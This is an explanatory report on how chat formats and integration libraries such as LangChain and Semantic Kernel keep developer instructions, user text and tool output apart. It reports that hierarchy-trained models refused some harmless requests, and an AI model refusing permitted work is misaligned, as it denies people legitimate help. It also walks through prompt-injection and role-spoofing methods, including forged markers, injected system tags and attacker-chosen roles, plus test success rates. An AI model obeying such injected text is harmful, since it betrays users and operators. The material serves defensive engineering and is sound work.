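# Role Separation in AI Integration Libraries: Chat Formats, Defaults and Error Handling

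## How a list of messages becomes one stream of tokens

Role separation means keeping text from different sources distinct in a large language model's input. A customer-service chatbot, for example, reads its developer's instructions, a customer's question, and perhaps an order record that a program fetched from a database. The chatbot should follow the developer's instructions but use the order record only as information. Developers usually leave labelling and joining these texts to an integration library, which is code that connects an application to a model. Examples include the software kits that model providers publish and independent projects such as LangChain and LiteLLM. Whether the model receives the labels intact depends a good deal on these libraries' defaults and on how they handle malformed input.

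An application sends requests to a model through an API, an interface between programs. For a chat model, the request includes a list of messages. Each message has two main fields, a role that labels the source of the text and content that holds the text itself. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers library for running models, lists the common roles as user (the person), assistant (the model's earlier replies) and system (instructions for how the model should act, usually at the start). A tool role holds the output of a program that the model asked the application to run, and some providers add a developer role. Programs commonly write the list in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, in which a question looks like this: `{"role": "user", "content": "What's 2+2?"}`.

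A language model continues a sequence of tokens and never receives the list of messages itself. Whatever its format, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", in the words of Hugging Face. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary, called its token id. A chat template first turns the list into text. The template is a model-specific program, usually written in the Jinja templating language, that writes out the messages in order with markers between them. A tokenizer then converts this text into ids (encoding), and it can also convert ids back into text (decoding). Many chat formats use reserved tokens for their markers, which are single ids that the model has learned to treat as boundaries.

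### One conversation in three forms

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a community article about training models to use tools, lists the actual token ids from an exchange with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. The user asks for 2+2, the model calls a calculator, and the application returns the result, 4. The table shows the input side of that exchange, with the markers described in words. It omits the model's tool call, which comes between the question and the result.

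| Part | As JSON | As rendered text | As token ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | none sent | opening marker, "system", line break, a default instruction, closing marker, line break | 151644, 8948, 198, 2610, 525, 1207, 16948, then twelve more ids for the rest of the instruction, then 151645, 198 |
| Question | `{"role": "user", "content": "What's 2+2?"}` | opening marker, "user", line break, "What's 2+2?", closing marker, line break | 151644, 872, 198, 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30, 151645, 198 |
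| Tool result | `{"role": "tool", "content": "4"}` | opening marker, "user", line break, opening "tool_response" tag, line break, "4", line break, closing "tool_response" tag, closing marker, line break | 151644, 872, 198, 27, 14172, 9655, 397, 19, 198, 522, 14172, 9655, 29, 151645, 198 |
| Start of the reply | none sent | opening marker, "assistant", line break | 151644, 77091, 198 |

Id 151644 opens every message and 151645 closes it. In the question, 17 is the digit 2, which appears twice, 10 is the plus sign and 30 is the question mark. The role label is an ordinary word, so its id (872 for "user") can also appear in the middle of a message. It is a label only when it comes directly after an opening marker.

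Two of the rows differ from what the caller sent. The caller wrote no system message, so the template supplied a sixteen-token one. The tool result, which the JSON labels "tool", arrives under the label "user". Only a `<tool_response>` tag still distinguishes it from something the person typed, and the tokenizer encodes that tag with ordinary ids, which the same text on a web page could also produce. In *Tool Calling*, a guide from the model developer Mistral that works through the same sum, a dedicated pair of reserved tokens encloses the tool result instead.

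The last row exists because the model only continues text. The template ends by opening an assistant message without closing it, so the most likely continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without this ending, the model may continue the user's message instead.

These numbers don't carry over to other vocabularies. *Tutorial 201* from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells model training as a service, renders a conversation for the later Qwen3.6 with a system message that the caller supplied: "Answer concisely; at most one sentence per response". The text becomes eleven tokens, with "concisely" split into three. The opening marker is spelled the same as in Qwen2.5, but its id is now 248045. Markers can differ even between models built from the same base model, as they do for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Hugging Face says that using the wrong markers would make such models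 perform drastically worse.

Where the model runs determines who does the conversion. For a hosted model, the provider does it, and the caller normally sees neither the string nor the ids. For a downloaded model, it is usually done by a serving engine, which is software such as vLLM, llama.cpp or Ollama that runs the model and answers requests. OpenAI tells developers in its format guide for the downloadable gpt-oss models that they don't need to worry about the formatting if they use an API or Ollama. Because the conversion is handled for them, many developers have never looked at the text their model receives.

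Libraries can also convert the list to token ids in two ways. Transformers renders the whole list as one string and then encodes it. Mistral's own library, mistral-common, encodes each message separately and, from the second version of its tokenizer on, places the marker ids around the results, as Mistral explained in an older guide. The difference matters for security. Once everything is one string, the tokenizer can identify markers only by their characters, because the string doesn't record which characters came from the template and which came from a user. A library that encodes piece by piece still has that record during encoding.

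### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

This labelling matters mainly because of prompt injection, in which an adversary inserts instructions that subvert the system designer's intent. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds by how the text gets in. In a direct injection, the application's own user types the instructions, for instance to make a translation service do something else. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in third-party material that the application reads, such as a search result or an email, and the user is often the victim. For example, an email assistant might forward the user's inbox to a stranger because a message in it contained instructions to do so.

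The OpenAI team traced both kinds to a missing notion of privilege. An operating system gives full rights only to trusted code, but the team argued that language models were executing every instruction as though it had those rights, whoever had written it. They trained the model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and, last, tool outputs.

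The ranking applies only when instructions conflict. If the system message sets up a car-sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the bot's purpose. If the user tells the bot to sell a car for one dollar, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't sensibly proceed. Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training examples to teach this. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. For web browsing, they simply treated every instruction found on a page as conflicting.

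They applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. They also reported that robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although they had deliberately kept jailbreaks out of the training data. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. GPT-3.5 is obsolete and the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but OpenAI still uses the idea. It documents a five-step order for gpt-oss (system, developer, user, assistant, tool), and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" in which every instruction has an authority level.

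This kind of ranking is a trained tendency. No component of the model checks the label and blocks the text, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can internally give too much weight to a lower-priority request.

### Three ways for separation to fail

In principle, a model can easily identify the source of any passage. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, it need only look back to the most recent reserved token that opens a message and read the role word after it. A transformer (the standard architecture of language models) needs only two layers to do this. But the method depends on three things: the software must guarantee that these tokens never come from message content, the software must supply the right role word, and the model must have learned this rule rather than a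 looser one that gave the same answers in training. Role separation can break at any of these three points, even if the other two hold.

Misplaced text is untrusted text that the application or a library has put under a role with more authority than its source deserves. For example, a developer might insert a customer's profile, or a document from a search index, into the system message. Every role marker is then correct, but a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will obey the wrong party. In a milder version, the developer puts instructions and data in the same message. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a summarising bot whose developer pastes the text straight after the request to summarise it. They advise putting the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message, so that the model has at least a boundary to notice.

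A forged boundary is text inside a message that imitates a marker, so that whatever follows seems to come from someone else. In the worst case, the tokenizer converts the imitation into the real reserved token. The model then receives the same ids that a real new message would have produced, and no amount of training on markers can help it tell them apart. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) shows that a tokenizer setting determines whether one marker of Microsoft's Phi-3 model becomes a single reserved id or six ordinary ids. A developer who prints the prompt as text may well see no difference, because, as Hugging Face notes, distinct id sequences can decode to the same string.

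A model can receive the right token ids from the software and still misread a boundary, attributing a passage to the wrong source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models follow the style of a text over its role tags when the two disagree. Edelman and colleagues could fool every model they tested with imitation markers that the tokenizer had correctly treated as plain text.

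These problems are worth distinguishing because different people have to fix them. Application designers are mostly responsible for misplaced text, although the Qwen2.5 template, which puts tool results under "user", shows that a label can be changed even after the developer has set it correctly. If a forged boundary turns into a reserved token, the fault is in the conversion software. Misreading has to be fixed by the people who train models, and application developers can only limit what a misled model is able to do.

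### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

People new to this problem often compare it to SQL injection, and they are partly right. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input between quotation marks, so a visitor who types a quotation mark can end the value early and add a command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, made the comparison in 2024 about tokenizers that convert marker text wherever they find it. It holds well for that step, because rendering everything into one string resembles pasting input into a query, while encoding each message on its own resembles supplying the values separately.

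The comparison with SQL injection holds only up to the model. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms, whereas a language model processes everything it reads by predicting the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, and recommends designing systems on the assumption that the model is "inherently confusable". This does not really contradict Karpathy, because a library can control which token ids the model receives almost as reliably as a parameterised query separates commands from values, but nobody can yet guarantee how the model will interpret those ids.

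The Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list that security teams use to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, divides the problem in a similar place. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry under command injection, covers products that build prompts from external data so that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. Its remedies include validating user input to keep out model-specific syntax such as markup tags. A usage note adds that a different entry may fit better when the problem is jailbreaking or reliance on third-party sources that should not have been trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. Misplaced text and forged boundaries therefore fit the class fairly well when faulty prompt construction is the cause, but a model's misreading of a well-built prompt fits poorly. The entry also states that models treat all instructions as legitimate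 by design, which is hard to reconcile with several years of hierarchy training.

### What to ask of a library

Since the guarantee about ids has to come from software, the useful questions about any integration library, serving engine or tokenizer are practical:

- What does it do by default? Few developers change a setting they have never heard of, so the default is what most applications run.
- How does a developer switch the behaviour off, or on? A protection may be a documented option, or it may exist only for those willing to replace the template.
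- What does the caller see when input violates the format? The software may raise an error, write a warning to a log, or carry out a silent repair, changing the input until the model accepts it and telling nobody.

In the arithmetic example, Qwen2.5's chat template by default adds a system message and relabels the tool result. A caller who asks for token ids gets a list of integers, with no warning about either change.

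## The chat formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models

Chat formats differ in whether their role markers are ordinary text or reserved tokens, and in who writes the markers. OpenAI and Anthropic both started with formats that developers could type by hand, then had developers send structured messages, which the companies converted into the model's format. The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't enforce a format this way because whoever runs the model controls every token it receives. Most of them instead replaced ordinary-text markers with reserved tokens.

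### OpenAI: ChatML, the developer role and harmony

On 1 March 2023 OpenAI released an API for the model behind ChatGPT. Its earlier GPT models had taken unstructured text. In the announcement, quoted in Keshwani's notes on chat templates, OpenAI said that the new models took a sequence of messages, which were still converted into tokens using a format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML).

In ChatML, one reserved token opens each message and another closes it. Between them are the role word, a line break and the content, all as ordinary text. Rickard's *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, published on the day of the launch, reproduces OpenAI's example, which is a list rather than a string. Each marker in the list is a small object with a "token" field, and everything else is plain text. Software that encodes the list can therefore distinguish a real marker from one typed into a message, because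 only the real marker is an object.

OpenAI's documentation also showed the same conversation as one long string. OpenAI labelled this form "unsafe" and warned that users could inject messages by typing the marker syntax, much as in SQL injection. The problem was public from the format's first day, seventeen months before Karpathy made the same comparison in the post that Willison quotes.

Developers who used OpenAI's own API couldn't send either form. Rickard noted that the API didn't include ChatML, although Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had hinted that it would come. Callers sent role and content fields, and OpenAI wrote the markers. Microsoft offered the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its Azure cloud. It let developers write the markers themselves and published a guide to composing ChatML prompts for the model. An Azure application that pasted a customer's message into such a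 prompt was using the form that OpenAI had called unsafe.

OpenAI (2024) introduced the developer role a year later, in May 2024, in the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec renamed the "system" role "developer" and reserved a "platform" role for messages that OpenAI itself adds. It also specified that the application always sets a message's role while the model generates the content, so a model under this scheme can't give its own output more authority by relabelling it.

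According to OpenAI's late 2026 documentation, developers can put their instructions in a message with the developer role or in a separate `instructions` parameter, which OpenAI describes as roughly equivalent. OpenAI compares the developer message to a function definition and the user message to the function's arguments. The API still accepts the older "system" role, and OpenAI's reference page ranks both "developer" and "system" messages above user messages. If a caller sends a bare string as input, the API treats it as the text of a user message rather than as a raw prompt.

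The `instructions` parameter applies only to the current request. An application can continue a conversation by passing the id of the previous response instead of resending the history, but according to OpenAI, the model's context then no longer includes the instructions from earlier turns. An application that sets its rules through this parameter only in the first request and continues this way will run without them from the second request on. The later requests are still valid, so nothing in the format alerts the developer.

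OpenAI had to publish the whole format, which it named harmony, for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI lists seven reserved tokens. A message consists of token 200006, a header, token 200008, the content and token 200007, in that order. The header contains the role and can also contain a channel, a recipient (the tool the message is addressed to) and a data type. Harmony uses a reserved token, 200008, to separate the role from the content, while ChatML uses only a line break.

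OpenAI's guide includes the token ids of a reply to "What is 2 + 2?". The last part, which gives the answer, is 200005, 17196, 200008, 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, 200002. Here 200005 marks a channel and 17196 is the ordinary word "final". The eight tokens of "2 + 2 = 4." follow the content marker, 200008, and 200002 signals that the model has finished.

The channel is a second label that divides one speaker's text by audience. The model writes its reasoning in the "analysis" channel, most function calls in "commentary" and its answer to the user in "final". OpenAI did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the answers and asks developers not to show it to users. An application therefore has to read the channels in the model's output correctly, as well as set the roles correctly in its requests. Once the model has given a final answer, the application should drop the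 reasoning behind it from the next request, but if the model has only called a tool, the application has to keep the reasoning.

Harmony is also a partial exception to the rule that applications set the role. The software supplies the role of the first message in a reply by ending the prompt with an opened assistant message. But the model can write several messages in one reply, and it generates the opening token and the word "assistant" for each later one. The parser has to check that word, because the format alone does not prevent the model from writing a different role.

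In harmony, the system message contains a fixed sentence that identifies the model as ChatGPT, the training cutoff and current date, the reasoning effort, the valid channels and any built-in tools. The application's own instructions, which most developers would call the system prompt, go in the developer message under an "Instructions" heading, together with the definitions of the functions that the model may call. Function results have the function's name in place of the role word, for example `functions.get_current_weather`. The `functions.` prefix keeps this label distinct from the user role even if a developer names a function "user".

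In OpenAI's ChatML, "system" meant the developer's instructions. In the 2024 specification it was an old name for the developer role, and in harmony it is a layer of settings above the developer. An adapter that matches roles by name alone will therefore put an application's instructions one level too high when it renders them for gpt-oss.

### Anthropic: from a transcript to the Messages API

Anthropic's first public format, used by its Text Completions API, was a transcript sent as one string. According to Anthropic's migration guide, each user turn began with `\n\nHuman:` and each reply with `\n\nAssistant:`. Text before the first `\n\nHuman:` served as the system prompt. The string ended with an open `\n\nAssistant:`, and the model continued from there.

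If a customer pasted in an old chat log that used the same two labels, Anthropic received the same kind of text that the application would have produced for a longer conversation. An application could search the customer's text for the labels before building the prompt, but the API could not do this for it.

Anthropic has deprecated this interface in favour of the Messages API. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, version 1.0 of its Python library removed support for text completions on 20 August 2026. The Messages API takes a list of messages, renames "human" to "user" and moves the system prompt into a separate `system` parameter. (The old name is persistent. One code sample in the guide by Anthropic still has a message with the role "human", a few paragraphs after explaining that the role is now "user".)

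Anthropic's Messages API has no tool role. When Claude calls a tool, the application returns the output in a user message, inside a block of type `tool_result`. The Qwen2.5 template also puts tool output under "user", but Anthropic's API marks it with a field in the request, which a web page can't create by containing certain characters. The developer has to use this block, because tool output sent as a plain text block looks like something the user typed.

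Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, but its API also accepts consecutive turns of the same role. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the API, states that the service combines such turns into one. If developers try to separate instructions from data by sending them as two user messages in a row, the model will therefore receive a single turn. Developers who want a boundary between roles have to put the instructions in the system prompt.

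#### System messages within a conversation

Until 2026, Claude models accepted system instructions only in the `system` parameter, according to the AWS page *Mid-conversation system messages*. Newer Claude models also accept messages with the role "system" inside the message list. Anthropic added this option to reduce costs for callers, who pay less when it can reuse the stored, processed beginning of a prompt. The system prompt sits near the start, so changing it invalidates everything stored after it, while adding an instruction at the end leaves the stored part intact.

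Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives the rules as of late 2026. A system message with content must follow a user message or an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. It must also be either the last message in the list or followed by an assistant turn. Any other position, including between a tool call and its result, returns a 400 (bad request) error. When instructions conflict, later system messages take precedence over earlier ones and over the `system` parameter.

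Support varies by model. Anthropic's list includes Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on. It omits Sonnet 5, although AWS describes the supported models more broadly as Opus 4.8 and "the Claude 5 family". A library that determines support by generation number could send Sonnet 5 a message it doesn't accept.

Anthropic tells developers never to put tool output, retrieved documents or web content in a system message, because this gives the text the authority of the operator, the business or developer who built the application. But on most of the supported models, it recommends the system role for a follow-up that a user types while Claude is still working through a series of tool calls. The application introduces the follow-up with a sentence explaining that the user sent it, and relies on the model to read that sentence and give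 the rest a user's authority. For an application whose users are strangers, the ordinary user role seems safer.

For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic advises against this. It trained both models to resist injections that arrive through tool results, so they may mistake a system message placed directly after a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it. Anthropic recommends adding the user's words to the user message that carries the result instead. The model may attribute the system message to the wrong source even when the request satisfies every placement rule and the label is correct, and the caller gets no error. This is a documented case of role confusion causing text to lose authority, which most discussions of the problem don't focus on.

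Two further features, both in beta in late 2026, increase the difference between what the caller sends and what the model reads. A system message can contain blocks that add or remove tools from that point on. These blocks are typed fields, so an attacker who gets text into a system message can influence Claude but can't add a tool that way. A developer can also mark a system message as valid for one turn only. After the next user message, even one that only returns tool results, the marked message stays in the caller's list but the model no longer receives it. Finding an instruction in the request log therefore doesn't prove that the model received it.

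#### Prefilled replies

Prefill means writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. In the transcript format, this needed no special feature because the caller could add words after the last "Assistant" marker. In the Messages API, the caller ends the list of messages with an assistant message, and the model continues from where that message ends. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* demonstrates this with a multiple-choice question, using the prefill "The answer is (" and a limit of one token, so Sonnet 4.5 can return little except a letter.

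Anthropic has been withdrawing prefilling. According to its *migration guide*, prefilling returns a 400 error on Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and its release notes state the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The error makes it easy to notice code that still depends on prefilling.

The change covers only the end of the list. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so these need not have come from Claude. OpenAI's reference page similarly says that assistant messages are presumed to be earlier output of the model. The assistant label is therefore the application's claim about where a text came from. If an application stores the conversation history in users' browsers and accepts it back from them, users can write the model's messages.

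### Open-weight models: from typed markers to reserved tokens

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a chat format whose markers were ordinary text. `[INST]` opened a user message and `[/INST]` closed it. System text went inside the first user message, between `<<SYS>>` and `<</SYS>>`. The only reserved tokens were those for the beginning and end of a sequence, which enclosed each exchange.

This means a user can imitate a system message exactly. Suppose one developer sends a system message and then a question. Another developer sends no system message, but a user types the SYS tags, the same system text and the same question, with matching line breaks. The template renders both conversations as the same string, which the tokenizer converts to the same ids, so the model cannot distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's. Meta's reference code rejected messages that contained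 these tags, but other software that ran the model needed its own check.

Mistral's first tokenizer version used the same INST markers. Mistral AI explains in *Control Tokens* that it gave them up because the tokenizer might split each marker into three tokens, which was inefficient, and because a user could type them into a message and break the template. Mistral's code already encoded each message separately at this point, but it added the markers to the text before encoding, so the tokenizer encoded real and typed markers the same way.

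From version 2 on, Mistral added new ids to the vocabulary during fine-tuning (the later training stage in which a model learns to follow instructions). It calls these control tokens and describes them as "existing only as a token ID". The code adds them only after it has encoded the user's text. If the user types a control token's bracketed text, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary tokens, whose ids differ from those of a real boundary.

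If an encoder never produces a reserved id from message content, a program can recover every boundary by scanning for reserved ids, and two conversations with different boundaries can never produce the same sequence of ids. This scan is impossible with text markers, because a typed marker has the same ids as a real one. Some encoders do produce reserved ids from message content, as a later section explains.

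Small differences in format accumulated across Mistral's later versions. Version 3 changed only the handling of tool calls. A variant, V3-Tekken, switched from the SentencePiece tokenizer library to OpenAI's tiktoken, which Mistral says removed a space that SentencePiece had added at each encoding step. A developer who writes the prompt by hand and copies the spacing from version 2 will send a V3-Tekken model different token ids from those it was trained on. Neither version had a marker for system text, which went into a user message until version 7 introduced a reserved pair of markers for it.

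Other developers did the same. Llama 3, released in April 2024, puts the role word between two reserved tokens that open and close the header, and ends each turn with a third. Alibaba's Qwen models use ChatML's markers, with the token ids shown in the arithmetic example. Volcengine's *ChatML vs Harmony*, a Chinese-language comparison, describes ChatML as the preferred format of many open models, particularly Qwen. Google's Gemma has reserved tokens for the start and end of a turn, and its role words are "user" and "model". Up to Gemma 3, it had no system role, so developers put their instructions in the first user turn.

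Mistral's format identifies the user's turn by a reserved token alone. Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and harmony name the speaker with an ordinary word after a reserved token, so the software has to control that word as well as the markers. ChatML and Gemma are the least strict, because only a line break marks where the role ends. If an application passes on a role name from outside that contains a line break, the text after the break becomes message content. Checking roles against a fixed list prevents this.

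The table compares the formats. For the open-weight models, "yes" in the last column means that anyone who runs the model can give it any string or token ids, although a company that hosts it may accept only messages.

| Format | Marker type | Roles | Where system text goes | Can the caller send a raw prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatML (OpenAI, 2023) | Reserved tokens; the role is an ordinary word | system, user, assistant | Its own message | Not in OpenAI's API; yes on Azure for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
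| OpenAI API (late 2026) | Hidden from the caller | developer or system, user, assistant | A developer message or the `instructions` parameter | No; a bare string counts as a user message |
| harmony (gpt-oss) | Reserved tokens, including one between header and content | system, developer, user, assistant, tool | The developer message; the system message holds settings | Yes |
| Anthropic Text Completions (deprecated) | Ordinary text | Human, Assistant | Before the first "Human" turn | Yes |
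| Anthropic Messages API (late 2026) | Hidden from the caller | user, assistant; system on newer models | The `system` parameter; on newer models also later messages | No |
| Llama 2 | Ordinary text within each exchange | system, user, assistant | Inside the first user message | Yes |
| Llama 3 | Reserved tokens around the role word | system, user, assistant; a tool role, named "ipython", from 3.1 | Its own message | Yes |
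| Qwen2.5 | Reserved tokens, as in ChatML; ordinary text around tool results | system, user, assistant; tool results appear under user | Its own message; the template adds one if the caller doesn't | Yes |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Reserved tokens; the role is an ordinary word | user, model | Inside the first user turn | Yes |
| Mistral V1 | Ordinary text | user, assistant | Inside a user message | Yes |
| Mistral V2 and V3 | Reserved tokens that also identify the role | user, assistant, tool | Inside a user message; reserved pair from V7 | Yes |

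## How applications put untrusted text into messages

A developer usually writes a prompt template once, with slots for the parts that change, such as a customer's question or a retrieved document. The application fills these slots for each request. Untrusted text gets its role at this point, before the chat template and the tokenizer run.

Some integration libraries divide a template into messages and then fill the slots within each message. Others fill the slots first and then parse the resulting text into messages. In the second case, the parser can't distinguish a message tag that the developer wrote from one that arrived in a variable, unless the library altered the variable's text beforehand.

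### Dividing first or filling first

`ChatPromptTemplate`, a class in LangChain, divides the prompt into messages before it fills in any variables. The developer gives it a list of roles and texts, such as `("system", "Answer questions about our tents.")` and `("human", "{question}")`, and LangChain treats each entry as a separate template. The customer's question then becomes the content of the human message. Even if the question contains some model's system marker, the list still has two messages with the same two roles.

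This guarantee covers only the list. A later step might still turn the copied marker into a real one, and a developer can put `{question}` in the system entry by mistake.

Filling in the template before splitting it into messages lets the developer keep a whole conversation in one readable file, loop over earlier turns, and leave out a message when some condition isn't met. LangChain also has code that works this way, in its support for Prompty, a file format that stores a prompt together with its settings. Its parser for these files turns the text of a chat prompt into a list of messages, looking up role words such as "system" and "human" in a table. An application that uses LangChain could therefore have either design.

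Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's library for adding models to applications, also fills in templates before splitting them into messages. Its templates originally could not separate roles, which Microsoft called one of their biggest limitations when it introduced a `<message>` tag. A template can now contain `<message role="user">{{$input}}</message>`. Semantic Kernel replaces `{{$input}}` with the input text, parses the result as XML and makes a chat message from each `<message>` tag.

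### Semantic Kernel's default encoding

Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) describes what happens when the variable contains message tags. In its example, the value is a closing message tag, an opening tag with the role "system", and a sentence. Without protection, the closing tag ends the user message early, and the sentence becomes a system message that the developer didn't write.

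Semantic Kernel now HTML-encodes every inserted value by default, so `<` becomes `&lt;` and the XML parser doesn't read it as the start of a tag. The parser decodes the content of each message after it has found the real message boundaries. The table shows the same value at each step in a template with a single user message.

| Stage | Default | With unsafe content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the variable | A closing message tag, an opening system tag, a sentence | The same |
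| Rendered prompt | One user message; the value's tags now read `&lt;/message&gt;&lt;message role=&#39;system&#39;&gt;` | An empty user message, followed by a system message with the sentence |
| Messages sent to the model | One user message with the original text, tags included | The empty user message and the system message |

Users still get answers to their questions as typed, even questions about HTML, because the text stays encoded only while the parser locates boundaries.

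The default also applies to the results of functions that a template calls, such as one that fetches an email. It also prevents a smaller attack. User messages in Semantic Kernel can contain text and image tags, so an unencoded variable could close the text tag and add an image from an address the attacker chooses.

Developers can switch the encoding off by trusting one input variable, all the function results in one template, or everything inserted by a template factory (the object that creates templates), which restores the old behaviour. The 2024 post calls the option `AllowUnsafeContent`, while Microsoft's later guidance uses `AllowDangerouslySetContent`. The Korean edition of Microsoft's documentation, *채팅 프롬프트에서 프롬프트 삽입 공격으로부터 보호*, also uses the older name.

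There are legitimate reasons to switch it off. For example, an application might store its whole system message, including the tags, in a variable. But Microsoft's example for this case marks both the system message and the user's input as trusted. The input in the example is a harmless question about Seattle. A developer who copies the code and connects the input variable to a real text box has no protection left.

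#### Escaping has to match the parser

HTML encoding works here because it replaces the characters that make up Semantic Kernel's message tags. Semantic Kernel's templates in Liquid, another templating language, originally separated messages with labels such as `system:` and `user:`. HTML encoding doesn't change colons, so a variable's value could still start a new message.

*Mitigating Prompt Injection in Liquid Templates* (LittleLittleCloud, 2024), a code change to Semantic Kernel, fixed this by replacing every colon in a variable with `&#58;` before filling the slot, splitting the text at the remaining labels, and then restoring the colons. Semantic Kernel then had to HTML-encode each message's content, because the next parser always decodes its input. An earlier plan used an unusual letter, Ġ, in place of the colon, but this would have changed any Ġ already in a message to a colon.

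A second, longer-lasting gap was that Semantic Kernel automatically encoded variables only if they were strings, according to Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025). If a developer passed a customer record as an object with a first and last name, Semantic Kernel inserted both names unencoded, even though the developer had never turned the protection off.

Since August 2025, Semantic Kernel has raised an exception when a template receives an object or a collection while encoding is on. Microsoft explains that the library can't reliably work out how to encode nested values. According to the exception's message, the developer should encode each field by hand and then set `AllowDangerouslySetContent` to true for that variable.

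An exception is much better than silently leaving text unencoded, but the remedy means that the option appears both in code that treats all input as trusted and in code that encodes every field. A reviewer who searches for the option therefore has to read each case. If someone later adds a field to the record and forgets to encode it, Semantic Kernel raises no exception because the option is already on.

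#### Two problems that encoding can't fix

Microsoft's *Using Liquid prompt template syntax with Semantic Kernel* gives the example of a chatbot for an outdoor equipment shop, whose system message includes the customer's first name, last name, age and membership status. Whatever a customer entered as a first name when registering therefore arrives with the authority of the system role. Escaping cannot fix this misplaced text, because an instruction in plain English contains no characters that need escaping.

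The same template loops over the chat history and writes `<message role="{{item.role}}">` for each entry, so the role itself comes from data. The word "system" contains no special characters either. If the application built the history itself, this is fine. If the history came from the customer's browser, the customer chooses the roles. (The sample also passes both the customer and the history as objects without setting the option, so Semantic Kernel's 2025 rule appears to reject it as written.)

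#### Microsoft Agent Framework

Agent Framework, Microsoft's successor to Semantic Kernel, may not include Semantic Kernel's template encoding. In a GitHub discussion, *Semantic Kernel prompt template syntax*, a Microsoft engineer asked what developers needed templated prompts for in the new framework. The developer who had raised the subject, christianarg, replied that his team used Semantic Kernel's templates because Microsoft had recommended them, and especially for their built-in protection against prompt injection.

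An application that builds its messages as objects does not need that encoding. But a team that migrates its old templates using its own rendering and parsing code has to write the encoding again, and it will see no error if it forgets.

Microsoft has since taken a broader approach to prompt injection in Agent Framework. In May, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced new security features and criticised the usual defences, a defensive system prompt or a handmade allowlist, because neither is deterministic. Semantic Kernel's encoding was deterministic but protected only the boundaries between messages.

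### HTML escaping and chat markers

Some applications write a conversation with its role markers into a template, fill it, and send the result to the model as one message without parsing it. No parser restores the escaped characters, so the model reads the escaped text. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) measured whether the escaping helps.

Handlebars is a templating language made for web pages. A slot with two braces, `{{document}}`, escapes the value, and a slot with three, `{{{document}}}`, inserts it raw. Escaping prevents a visitor's text from adding code to a page, so it replaces characters with special meaning in HTML, mainly angle brackets, quotation marks and the ampersand. It doesn't change square brackets, colons or hash signs, which are harmless in HTML.

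The two-brace form in Handlebars escapes angle brackets, which breaks up the ChatML and Llama 3 markers because they begin and end with those characters. It also breaks up Llama 2's `<<SYS>>`, but it doesn't change `[INST]`, Anthropic's old `Human:` and `Assistant:` labels, or the Markdown headings, such as `### System`, that many developers use in handwritten prompts. The Handlebars documentation presents the two-brace form as the safe one, but developers who follow that advice get no indication of which markers it covers.

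Rashidi tested how models respond to the resulting prompts in 16 scenarios, two for each of eight kinds of application, including email triage, code review and translation. Each prompt contained the developer's instruction, a secret the model was never to reveal, a task, and one slot the attacker controlled. The attacker tried either to make the model drop its task and print a certain string, or to extract the secret. Rashidi ran every scenario with seven marker styles, in raw and escaped slots, three times on each of four models. Including a control with no attack, the experiment took 5,760 trials and cost $1.63.

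The table shows how often three of the four models dropped their task. Results for the raw slot are before the arrow, and results for the escaped slot are after it. The fourth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never dropped its task.

| Marker style | Markers that survive escaping | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare instruction) | n/a | 96% → 94% | 88% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
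| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 100% → 100% | 88% → 88% | 88% → 88% |
| Human and Assistant labels | 2 of 2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 98% |
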